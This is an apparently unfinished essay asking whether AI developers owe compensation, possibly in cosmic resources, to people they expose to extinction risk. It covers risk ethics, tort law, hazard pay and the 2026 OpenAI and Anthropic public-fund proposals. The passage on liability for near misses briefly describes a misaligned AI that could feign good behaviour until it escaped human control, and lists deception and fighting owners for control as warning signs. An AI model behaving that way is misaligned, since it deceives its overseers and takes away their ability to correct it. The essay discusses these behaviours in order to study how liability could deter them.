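Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but his exception depends on fair exchange. Others may expose a person to a risk if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but all benefit from being able to drive. In lecture slides published by KTH, the Stockholm university where he taught, Hansson calls it a myth that decisions about risk should weigh total risks against total benefits. In his view, a large gain for some people does not by itself justify endangering others.

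The housemate fails Hansson's test because the sleeper gains nothing from the game. An AI project would also fail it if the girl bore the danger and other people kept the gains. Sharing the benefits would then be part of what makes the exposure acceptable, and someone would have to arrange it before or during the risky period. A payment that survivors decided on later might be welcome, but it could not make the earlier exposure fair.

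### Who could be paid, and when

Most legal systems make people pay for the injuries they cause. In *Liability and risk* (1996), McCarthy argues for basing liability instead on the risk a person imposed. Such theories are appealing partly because they reduce the role of luck. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and only one of them hit him. Both were equally careless, so it seems arbitrary that one should owe a great deal and the other nothing.

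If imposing a risk creates a debt, it may seem strange that careless drivers who hit nobody pay nothing. McCarthy's explanation, as Handfield and Pisciotta present it, is that there are several ways of paying for a risk:

- Under the *Direct Payment rule*, the person who imposes the risk pays its expected cost to everyone exposed.
- Under the *Natural Lottery rule*, that person guarantees to cover the whole loss if it happens. The guarantee itself is the compensation, even for people who never need to use it.

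Handfield and Pisciotta add a hybrid, in which everyone who imposes a risk contributes the risk's expected cost but only injured people receive money. They compare it to a risk-pooling scheme proposed by Christopher Schroeder, whose *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (1990) also concerns liability for risk. Suppose each of ten drivers imposes on each of the other nine a 5% risk of an injury costing $200. Each driver would be liable for nine contributions of $10, but would pay only if one of the ten was hurt.

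The guarantee works well for most accidents because it requires no estimate of how much risk each person imposed, and the injured are normally still alive to be paid. It fails when the harm is death. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a patient whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation that slightly raises her chance of a fatal cancer. No sum could make up for her death, but she might have accepted the small extra risk for a fee, so they suggest paying her immediately.

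Human extinction would kill heirs and insurers along with the victims, so a guarantee of compensation for it is worthless, as is any pool that pays only the injured. Developers or governments could compensate everyone beforehand with money, but not with distant galaxies, which nobody can use until the transition has succeeded. Compensation in cosmic resources can therefore go only to survivors.

A promise to pay survivors can still be real compensation. A person who faces a probability *p* of losing something worth *L* has an expected loss of *pL*. A payment *W* that she gets only if she survives is worth (1 − *p*)*W* to her in advance, so it makes up for the risk when

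*W* = *pL* / (1 − *p*).

If the sleeper's life is worth 60 units, a payment made before the shot would have to be 10 units, and a payment made only on survival would have to be 12. The difference is small for small risks, but the survivor's payment grows quickly as the risk rises, reaching *L* at a risk of 50% and 19 times *L* at 95%. The formula works only if the payment and the loss can be measured on one scale, which many people would deny when the loss is a life.

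For a promise to offset the risk, people must also have had it when they ran the risk. A credible promise gives them a better life if they survive, in return for a smaller chance of surviving. If the housemate decides years later to leave the sleeper some money, the gift does not improve the sleeper's prospects on the night of the shot, and the sleeper is no worse off than if the gun had stayed in its drawer. Similarly, a share of the stars that nobody had promised could not offset the original risk, so it would have to be redress for a wrong.

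### What American law pays for

Courts rarely pay for exposure alone. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, describe it as one of the most basic rules of negligence law that a person cannot sue over a risk that never harmed her, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. They think the rule is mistaken. (This is Ronen Perry, not the Stephen Perry who denies that risk is a harm.)

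The US Supreme Court applied a similar rule in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter, had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1% and 5%. He was healthy, but he sued for his distress and for the cost of future check-ups. The Court held that a worker without symptoms could not recover damages for distress under the federal statute covering railway employees, and it refused him a lump sum for the check-ups. Buckley's claim was stronger than the sleeper's because he at least knew about the asbestos.

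*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) comes closer to her case. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court allowed the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to businesses to sue for damages, but not the other 6,332, because their false alerts had stayed in the company's files. The Court imagined a woman who gets home safely with a reckless driver behind her, and agreed that this would normally be a reason to celebrate, not to sue. But it accepted that a person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can ask a court to order that it stop.

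The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 compensates people exposed to radiation only if they have had one of the listed diseases, although they need not prove that radiation caused it. It covers uranium workers, people who took part in atmospheric nuclear tests and "downwinders", who lived where fallout from the tests landed. Congress acknowledged in the Act that the government had subjected people to increased risk in the interests of national security, which seems to favour a risk-based claim, but healthy people with the same exposure get nothing. The programme lapsed in 2024. When Congress renewed it in July 2025, it raised the payment for downwinders from $50,000 to $100,000 and added new areas, but kept the disease requirement.

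The programme pays for injury, but it makes the link between exposure and injury much easier to establish. The two Supreme Court decisions refuse damages for exposure alone. The sleeper could still have a moral claim. If McCarthy is right, courts can refuse to compensate people who have not been harmed because those who are injured, or their families, can recover damages later. That justification does not apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, so ordinary practice is weaker evidence against a claim based on extinction risk than it first appears.

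Courts sometimes award money for a wrong that caused no loss. Someone who walks across another person's field without damaging it has still trespassed, and the owner may get a token sum, often a dollar. If the sleeper's claim is of this kind, she is due an acknowledgement but not a large sum. A similar claim over extinction risk could support some share of cosmic resources, but not, by itself, a large one.

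Rosenberg, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, suggests deterrence as another reason for making people pay for risk. When a product or pollutant exposes large numbers of people, he considers deterrence the strongest justification for claims based on risk, and perhaps the only one. Deterrence requires that the person creating the danger lose money, but it does not determine who should receive it. A fine paid into a fund for safety research might deter AI developers as well as payments to eight billion people would, and the girl would have no special claim to it.

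### Stopping the risk instead

If the sleeper's brother had heard the cylinder spinning, he should have taken the gun away rather than sought payment on her behalf. Many people would likewise say that the proper remedy for a serious risk of human extinction is to prevent it. McCarthy's theory partly supports them. He holds that people may use proportionate force to prevent someone from impermissibly imposing a risk on others, and that governments may punish such impositions. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *TransUnion*, where a risk of future harm can justify an order to stop even if it cannot justify damages.

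But prevention is a remedy only while the danger lasts. By morning the brother can no longer stop anything, and the only questions left are whether the housemate should be punished, apologise or pay. The argument for stopping the risk also assumes that the risk is unjustified. If the benefits of AI development were great enough to justify the danger, nobody would have a duty to stop it, and compensation would be the natural remedy, as it was for the neighbour's medicine. If the benefits were not great enough and developers went ahead anyway, it would be strange for survivors to have a weaker claim because the developers had behaved worse.

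The inference rules out using the promise of a share as a substitute for prevention. A housemate who leaves cash by the bed before she fires has not bought permission to fire. Someone who would have refused the gamble at any price does not agree to it by spending the money afterwards.

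## Hazard pay and whether living people have earned it

People in dangerous jobs regularly receive extra pay for the risks they take, even if they are never hurt. A soldier who spends a quiet year in a war zone keeps the extra pay she got for serving there. If living people were in her position, those who survived the AI transition unharmed would still have earned a share of cosmic resources by going through the danger.

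The U.S. Department of Labor's *Hazard Pay* defines hazard pay as additional pay for hazardous duty or work involving physical hardship. It presupposes a task and someone who wants it done, and usually that person and the worker have agreed on terms. The main federal wage law does not require hazard pay, so American workers generally get it only if they or their unions bargain for it.

Hazard pay is only one of the payments that can follow danger. Suppose a bomb-disposal technician gets an extra $100 for each device she makes safe. That is hazard pay, and she gets it even if nothing ever explodes. If her employer knowingly gives her a defective suit, he owes her compensation for a wrong, however much hazard pay she has had. If she runs back into a building to save a stranger, she may get a prize for bravery, which rewards merit. If she loses a hand, her insurance pays because of the injury.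 The reserve for altruists in the *AI 2040* epilogue also rewards merit, and *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that people could easily game such a scheme.

### Why danger raises wages

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, Book I, Chapter X), Adam Smith explained why unpleasant work tends to pay more. Where people can freely choose and change their jobs, the overall balance of advantages and disadvantages tends to even out across jobs. Suppose two warehouses both pay $800 a week, and one has a machine that occasionally kills someone. Workers leave the dangerous warehouse for the other. To keep enough of them, the owner has to make the machine safe or raise the wage, say to $850. Economists call the extra $50 a *compensating wage differential*. If the workers could not leave, the owner could keep both the machine and the old wage.

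Adam Smith noticed that some dangers do not raise wages. Trades known to be very unhealthy always paid very well, but common soldiers earned less than common labourers. He thought young men enlisted anyway because they overrated their luck and imagined chances of distinction that never came. He also thought people mind a danger less when they hope to escape it by courage and skill. Neither would help against extinction, so on Smith's reasoning people would demand high pay to bear that risk if they had the choice.

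Modern evidence for the theory is mixed. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, calls it a cornerstone of labour economics but describes persistent doubts about the estimates. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, gives one reason for these doubts. In a perfectly competitive market, no worker could do better by changing employers, but in real markets some jobs are better than others, and jobs with good conditions tend to pay more too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Risk without reward* disputes that higher wages fully compensate workers for danger, and points to their weaker bargaining power.

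Even perfect competition would not produce a wage differential for extinction risk, because the risk is the same in every job. A baker who fears that AI will kill everyone would be no safer as a carpenter, so her employer does not have to pay her more to keep her. An engineer at an AI company would be no safer if she left, either. She might ask for more money because she dislikes contributing to the risk, but that money would not be compensation for bearing the risk herself.

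### What people receive for dangerous work

On 1 October 2026, the US military raised hostile fire pay to $450 a month and imminent danger pay to $275 a month, or $9.16 a day, according to MyNavy Career Center's *Pay and Personnel Information Bulletin 26-26* (2026). Service members cannot receive both at once. The maximum for each had been $225 a month, Army Times' *Danger pay for US troops could double, expand to more regions* (2026) reported. MyMilitaryBenefits' *Pentagon proposes danger pay increase* dates the previous rise to 2003 and calculates that $225 then was worth about $404 in 2026 money, so imminent danger pay still buys less than it did 23 years ago.

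The U.S. Air Force's *Imminent Danger Pay (IDP)* limits danger pay to days on official duty in a designated area. A shopkeeper who has lived there all his life may face the same danger for much longer, but he gets nothing because the military has not asked him to do anything.

The American Rescue Plan Act of 2021 let state and local governments use federal money for premium pay to essential workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could add up to $13 an hour to a worker's wages, to a limit of $25,000 per person, but not for work done from home. Ordinary wages rose little in response to the new danger. In *Do Workers Undervalue COVID-19 Risk?*, Gian, Gupta and colleagues (2024) combined wage data with death certificates from 2020 and 2021. Full-time workers earned $24 a week more in jobs where the risk of dying from COVID-19 was 1 in 1,000 higher, compared with $320 a week more for other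 fatal risks of the same size. They write that the results are consistent with workers substantially underestimating or undervaluing the risk, and people who do not recognise a danger will not hold out for more money even if they are free to refuse the job.

In human infection studies, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test vaccines or learn about a disease. *Payment in challenge studies* (Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) reports payment details for 25 such studies. The total per volunteer ranged from nothing to £3,393, with a mean of £1,326. Two studies of the same pathogen, both in low- or middle-income countries, paid £15.36 and £38.50 a day. The research team had taken risk into account in only eight of the 18 studies with information on how the payment was set.

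Many research guidelines warn against paying for risk, partly because a large offer might distort a volunteer's judgement. Grimwade and colleagues reply that ethics boards should already have rejected any study with unreasonable risks, and that low pay is more likely than high pay to exploit volunteers. They propose paying an unskilled worker's hourly wage plus a supplement for risk. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* similarly argues that merely covering volunteers' costs fails to recognise their burdens, including their exposure to risk.

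Members of the public seem to agree that risk should affect payment. Only about 1% of the 264 people in Grimwade and colleagues' British sample thought it should not, compared with 37% of the experts. But the amounts they favour are modest. The British respondents favoured about three times the minimum wage. In a Singapore survey described in *An Ethical Analysis of Public Attitudes towards Controlled Human Infection Studies*, the most popular rate was S$30 an hour, when median full-time earnings were about S$25. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Should practice and policy be revised to allow for risk-proportional payment*, add that paying for risk might change the total only slightly in the kinds of studies that boards now accept.

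All these sums are tiny compared with a galaxy. Ten years of imminent danger pay comes to $33,000, which is less than one year of the $40,000 income that Bostrom and colleagues imagine for everyone in a very rich future. One reason is that the risks are small. The most dangerous study that Grimwade and colleagues described to their respondents carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and a person facing a 1 in 10 chance would want far more money.

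Hazard pay also does not usually grow with the success of the work. A soldier who helps capture an oilfield gets her $450 a month and no share of the oil. Some dangerous work has paid in shares. Whaling crews, for example, took a fraction of the proceeds instead of a wage, but they agreed on the fraction before they sailed.

### Conscripts and veterans

Conscripts are a closer match for living people than volunteers are, because they did not agree to the risk. The state puts them in danger and they cannot lawfully refuse, yet most people think the state owes them something for their service.

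Compulsion stops workers from bargaining for higher wages. Smith reports that in wartime the British navy forced 40,000 or 50,000 sailors out of merchant ships. The resulting scarcity let the remaining merchant sailors bargain their pay up from between 21 and 27 shillings a month to between 40 and 60. The sailors whom the navy had seized did not get this increase, because basic navy pay stayed at its 1653 level until the mutinies of 1797.

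Governments sometimes compensate for this after a war. The Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944, known as the GI Bill, offered American veterans of the Second World War up to $500 a year for tuition, a living allowance while they studied, home loan guarantees, and up to a year of unemployment benefits at $20 a week. Draftees and volunteers qualified on the same terms, normally after ninety days of active service, and longer service entitled them to more schooling.

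Eligibility for the GI Bill did not depend on how much danger a person had faced. An army clerk who never left Kansas qualified, but merchant seamen did not, although enemy attacks killed thousands of them. They were civilians and had received bonuses for sailing through war zones. The federal government recognised them as veterans only in 1988. The GI Bill is therefore a good precedent for paying people whom the state has compelled to serve, but a poor one for paying people for bearing risk.

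The people whom AI developers expose to extinction risk are more like Londoners during the bombing of 1940 than like conscripts, whom a state drafts to do something, such as drive a truck or hold a trench. Britain paid pensions to civilians disabled by the bombs, but did not pay everyone else for having lived through the raids. Some Londoners performed a service, by watching for fires from the rooftops or keeping the factories running, while others, such as babies in the shelters, bore much the same risk without performing one.

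### Four people in the AI transition

A safety researcher, who tries to make AI systems less dangerous, has no better claim to hazard pay for extinction risk than a baker has, even though she looks like the best candidate for it. Her employer and much of the public want her work done, but the work is not what endangers her. A bomb-disposal technician would be safer in another job, whereas a safety researcher who had become a baker would face the same extinction risk, or a slightly higher one if all her colleagues had become bakers too. She may still have a claim to good wages or to a reward for merit.

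An AI company employee who holds shares has already agreed to her terms. Her shares will be valuable if the transition goes well and property rights survive it, so they work much like a payment promised to survivors. If she wanted more because of the danger, she could have asked for it or turned the job down. Turning it down would hardly have made her safer, but it would have kept her from helping to create the risk. Any payment beyond the shares would need some other justification.

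A taxpayer whose government funds AI is like a conscript in that the state has made her contribute to a project it wants. But she contributes money, and she would be in just as much danger if she had paid no tax. If her contribution entitles her to anything, it entitles her to something like an investor's return, which would not depend on the extinction risk she bore.

The girl in Azerbaijan has no task and no employer, and nobody involved in the project wants anything from her, so by the standards of hazard pay she has earned nothing. This makes it awkward to defend risk-based claims as hazard pay, because her case made such claims attractive in the first place.

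### Whether being exposed is a service

Sometimes a person's task is to be exposed to a risk. A volunteer in an infection study may do little except lie in bed with a fever and give blood, but the researchers cannot run the study without exposing somebody to the disease. We can test whether a person's exposure helps a project by imagining that she moves out of danger. The study would lose a participant if the volunteer went home uninfected. But if the girl could somehow move to a refuge that no AI could reach, the developers would lose nothing, and most of them would be glad that she was safe.

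The best reply is to consider everyone together rather than one person alone. No developer could have moved all of humanity to a refuge. On this view, exposing eight billion people was therefore as necessary to the transition as infection is to the study, and anyone who later benefits from cosmic resources will do so because those people bore the risk.

Some of the risk may not have been necessary. If a delay like the one in *AI 2040* would make superintelligence safer, the extra risk of going faster is needed only to reach it sooner.

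People can also be unavoidably exposed to a risk without providing a service. Nobody can drive to the coast without slightly endangering the people who live along the road, but those people are not working for the driver. The infection study would fail if volunteers were not exposed to the disease, because the researchers learn from what happens to them. But AI development would go at least as well if the extinction risk fell to zero tomorrow, so the danger to the girl is a side effect that contributes nothing to the work.

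Defenders could say instead that people supply their toleration. Developers need the public not to stop them, so voters who could have demanded a ban but didn't have given them something of value. This is more like a service, and it could have a price. But this argument favours people with the power to obstruct the project, such as citizens of the countries where the leading companies work, and it gives no claim to the girl, who cannot tolerate a project she has never heard of.

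The need to expose everyone supports a different kind of claim. In McCarthy's example, someone takes a neighbour's medicine to survive, and the neighbour is due the value of the medicine rather than a wage. If the girl has a similar right to her safety, she is due compensation for what the developers took, whether or not she has done anything to earn it.

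## Whether the debt falls on those who impose the risk

Someone who takes her neighbour's medicine to survive has to replace it from her own resources, not with medicine taken from a third neighbour. By the same reasoning, if AI developers owe the girl in Azerbaijan compensation for endangering her, they should give her something that would otherwise be theirs, which distant galaxies are not. No company owns a galaxy, and governments have none to offer either, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of outer space. Compensating the girl with stars would take them from whoever else might have had them, and most of those people had no part in building AI.

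Under this objection, she still has a claim, but not one to cosmic resources. How much this weakens the case for giving her a share of those resources depends on who the debtors are, what they own, and whether they would gain a right to anything more if their project succeeded.

### Who imposes the risk

An *imposer* is anyone whose choices create or raise the extinction risk that other people bear. The companies that train the most capable AI models are the obvious candidates, since they decide what to build and when. Some acknowledge the danger. Anthropic, for example, has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

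The investors who pay for the work are often also the suppliers who make it possible. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised over $107 billion in November 2026 through a stock-market listing and a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven sell chips or computing power. Google also trains its own models, so it is a developer that both invests in and supplies a competitor.

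Governments permit the work, and some urge companies on to beat a rival country. They can also slow it down. In mid-2026 OpenAI delayed the broad release of its model GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat*. A government that can hold back a dangerous project but lets it continue is partly responsible for the danger. Customers contribute too, because their payments give companies a reason to build the next model.

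Contributing to a risk does not always make a person answerable for it. A chip company that invests in a developer can easily learn what the developer says about extinction, but a pensioner whose retirement fund tracks the stock market may not know that she owns part of Nvidia.

### Dividing a risk that many people raise a little

Most of those who impose the risk can say that the danger would be much the same without them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover showed in the 1970s why that excuse is suspect. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food. If each bandit owed only for the noticeable difference he made to any one villager, none of them would owe the villagers anything.

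The obvious alternative is to charge each party for the amount by which the total risk would fall if that party withdrew. This has problems too, because the charges can add up to more or less than the total risk. Suppose three companies are racing to build advanced AI with chips that only one supplier can make. The extinction risk is 10% with all three in the race, 9% with two, 6% with one, and zero without the supplier. Each company's withdrawal would lower the risk by one percentage point, and the supplier's would lower it by ten, so the four would be charged for 13 points in total when the risk is only 10. If the supplier were exempt, the companies would be charged for three points and nobody would be charged for the other seven.

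The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up to the total. It considers every order in which the four parties could have joined the project and averages what each one adds on joining. The supplier's share comes to 6.25 points and each company's to 1.25, for a total of 10. The supplier may object that it only sold chips. The calculation measures only how much each party's participation mattered, so a fair division would also have to account for what each knew, intended and earned. In the real case, nobody knows the percentages.

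Courts use cruder rules. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let her recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule for AI could use each developer's share of computing power. In *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two careless hunters, the same court had held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot did not cause it. Both rules make the people who created the danger bear the difficulty of dividing responsibility.

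Developers also argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. If that is true of a company, its presence lowers the risk, and the company may owe less. But every company can say this about its competitors, and they cannot all be right. The argument also does not reduce the debt of governments that could have stopped all the companies at once.

### When the people at risk also impose it

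Many living people both owe the debt and are owed it, because they invest in AI companies or use their products. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its listing for individual investors. That is up to 196 million shares, or about 1% of the company. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT users, whom Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts at 8.5% of weekly users. This implies that roughly one living person in seven uses ChatGPT every week.

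If everyone had raised the risk by the same amount, each person would owe the others exactly what they owed her, and the debts would cancel. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher argued similarly about accidents that people should be liable for *nonreciprocal* risks, meaning those greater than the risks their victims impose on them. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no comparable risk to him. Like them, the girl in Azerbaijan bears a risk from others without imposing a comparable one.

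A paying customer is somewhere in between. Her contribution to the risk is tiny, but so is her share of the compensation, so what she owes could easily cancel what she is due. Suppose that OpenAI were the only developer, that everyone alive were owed $1,000, and that its customers were responsible for 1% of the risk, in proportion to what they paid. The whole debt would be $8.2 trillion, and the customers' part $82 billion. Someone who pays $20 a month supplies about six billionths of OpenAI's revenue, which was around $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. She would owe about $490 and keep about $510 of her $1,000. If customers were responsible for 3% of the risk, she would owe more than she was due.

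The debt is harder to assign to voters, because some vote for candidates who want to restrict AI and others have no real choice. But if a government pays compensation, the money comes from taxes, which people pay however they voted. American downwinders, for example, help fund the programme that compensates them for radiation exposure. Within one country, such a payment largely moves money among the people who were at risk. Compensation would do more for the girl, because taxpayers in the United States or China would be paying someone who had no vote in either country.

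### Charging companies for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay before a catastrophe. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Even a disaster far smaller than extinction could bankrupt the developer and cause more damage than any plausible insurance policy would cover. A company that expects to pay only for ordinary accidents therefore takes too many risks.

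Weil would use *punitive damages*, which courts add to the damages that compensate a victim. Suppose an AI system causes an accident that its developer can afford to pay for, and the precautions that would have prevented it would also have made a catastrophe less likely. The court would charge the developer for both the accident and the uninsurable risk the developer took, even though the catastrophe never happened. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* discusses such a near miss, in which a drug company's AI system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators do not share, but reveals this early enough for people to shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

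In the simplest version, the punitive award is the expected uninsurable harm divided by the chance that the project leads to a case a court can hear. The court divides by that chance because the developer pays only if such a case arises. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and the court values each life at $1 million. The expected harm from extinction is then $8.2 billion, and the award would be $820 billion. If the extinction risk were 1 in 100,000, the award would be $8.2 trillion, which no AI company could pay.

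The substitute for a debt that can't be collected may also be impossible to collect. To address this, Weil would require developers to buy insurance before they train or deploy a dangerous system, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company that could not get an affordable policy would not be allowed to proceed. He would also apply *strict liability*, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

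In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula for damages that avoids estimating the probability of extinction. The developer would pay (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*, where *H* is the harm done, *M* and *F* are values set by policy, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include intentional deception and an AI fighting its owners for control of itself. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 3, an accident that does $9 million of harm, with four of the signs contributing, would cost the developer $810 million. Courts can apply this formula more easily, but the result matches the real risk only if policymakers happen to choose the right values for *M* and *F*.

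Weil's proposal depends on near misses. He concedes that if the most worrying dangers are unlikely to cause smaller incidents first, the expectation of liability probably won't deter developers enough. Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore make the award depend on how closely the risk of such accidents is correlated with the risk of catastrophe, which a court would find difficult to measure. Informed people also disagree widely about the extinction risk, and each side in a trial would hire experts whose estimates supported its case.

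American law would also have to change, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and no court has based them on a catastrophe that did not occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers create risks for other people.

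The scheme would be an odd way of paying those people, because the plaintiffs in the drug company's case could receive $820 billion for a risk that everyone shared, while the girl would receive nothing. Some American states, including Georgia and Oregon, already take a share of certain punitive awards for public use, and a law could similarly send the money to a worldwide fund.

### What the companies could pay

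OpenAI's last confirmed valuation, in March 2026, was $852 billion. That is about $104 for each of 8.2 billion people, or roughly eleven days of the imminent danger pay that American troops receive. Investors reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* relied on unnamed sources, and The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no statement from OpenAI. Anthropic's value is easier to establish because its shares now trade publicly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts it at about $1.5 trillion at the listing price of $83 a share. The shares closed their first day 17% above that price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

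Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that a larger pool, 5% of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, would be worth about $800 billion, which implies a combined value of about $16 trillion for the six companies.

| What is divided | Value | Per living person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $104 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 (unconfirmed) | $1.25 trillion | $152 |
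| Anthropic at its listing price | $1.5 trillion | $183 |
| All six companies | about $16 trillion | about $1,950 |

Handing over all six companies, including their search engines, social networks and other businesses, would give each person about seven months of danger pay. Even this overstates what they could pay, because share prices reflect hopes of future profit and would fall if the companies had to give that profit away. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue.

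The people who impose the risk could therefore pay a modest claim out of what they now own, but not a large one. If a 10% chance of death calls for more than $2,000 in compensation, the money would have to come from someone else, or the debt would have to be paid by some other means.

### The company funds of 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed sharing some of their wealth with the public. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes among its policy ideas a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves open who would put in the initial money and suggests, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that policymakers and AI companies work this out together.

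OpenAI warns of a loss of control over AI in the same policy paper, but the reported case for the fund is economic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI writes that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". The fund is a response to that danger, which would exist even if AI could not kill anyone.

A more specific proposal surfaced in July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government the stake and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to do the same. The proposal was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and intended to give the public a share of AI's upside. The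 stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. If all six companies in Hill and Menke's estimate took part, their combined stakes would be worth about $2,350 per American, and the girl in Azerbaijan would have no claim on them.

The stake could also increase the risk. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in OpenAI when deciding whether to limit the release of its models. Notes from the Circus calls the offer "political insurance". If the stake made the government less willing to stop a dangerous project, it would be a poor way to compensate people for the danger.

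Anthropic announced its own plan in October in "Investing in the public benefit". It intends to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to disclose, the board may add another 2%. The fund could make large donations to nonprofit organisations or "direct distributions to specific populations", in Anthropic's words, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic gave the effect of AI on jobs as an example.

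At the listing price, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $75 billion, or $9 for every living person. But the company has not promised anything to every living person. The fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary, and Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company has not said who will be eligible or when it will pay. If Anthropic owes people a debt for the risk it imposes, creating the fund does not yet repay it, because the company still holds the money and can choose later who receives it.

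The reported reasons for these transfers are shared prosperity, public benefit and disruption to work. They do not include exposure to extinction risk, although both companies acknowledge such dangers elsewhere. Campaigners outside the companies also tend to give other reasons. Signatories of the AI Pledge for Humanity promise to support a universal income paid from AI's gains, on the grounds that developers built their systems from writing, art and publicly funded research. This is a claim based on labour, so it would favour a prolific novelist over the girl.

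### Whether imposers may pay from what success brings

People often pay debts from future income. A driver who injures a cyclist may pay him from her wages for the next ten years. Developers could pay for the risk once they have succeeded, when they might be thousands of times richer. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a version of this, the *Windfall Clause*, under which an AI company would commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

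This works for profits because they would belong to the company. Suppose Anthropic's value rose a hundredfold from its listing price, the fund used that price as its baseline, and the board approved another 2% for each successive 50% rise. The fund's stake would grow from 5% to 27%, worth about $40 trillion. Dividing it equally among the living would give each person about $4,900, a meaningful sum for most people but far less than a galaxy.

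A developer's success makes the stars reachable but does not make them the developer's property. Suppose a prospector blasts a tunnel under a mountain that the villagers below own in common. The blast could have buried them all in a landslide, but instead it exposes a seam of gold. He offers them half the gold as compensation for the danger. The villagers can answer that the gold was already theirs and that he still owes them for the danger. If living people have an equal claim to the stars regardless of the risk they bear, a developer who offers them stars as compensation is in the prospector's position.

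If the developer owned the stars because her machines reached them first, she could use them to compensate the girl. But then the people who imposed the risk would own all of reachable space, apart from whatever they owe, and few supporters of the girl's claim would accept that. A developer could instead buy stars with her profits and give them to the girl. This would fully meet the objection, but someone else would first need valid title to the stars in order to sell them.

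Governments have sometimes settled debts with resources that were out of reach when they made the promise. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress promised land to soldiers who served until the end, and many later received tracts in Ohio. Much of the harm fell on the Native Americans who lived there. As far as anyone knows, nobody lives in the galaxies that probes could reach, so the closest parallel to those Native Americans would be later generations who might have used the galaxies.

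This precedent suggests how the claim could survive. Governments could agree to set aside some unowned stars for everyone who had been in danger, much as a legislature assigns public land. The people who imposed the risk would not be providing the compensation, so the agreement would not discharge their debt. Its supporters would also have to explain why exposure to risk should count for more than need, equality or the interests of people born later. They might argue that people who benefit from a danger owe those who bore it, even if someone else caused it.

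### Whether imposers should forfeit their own shares

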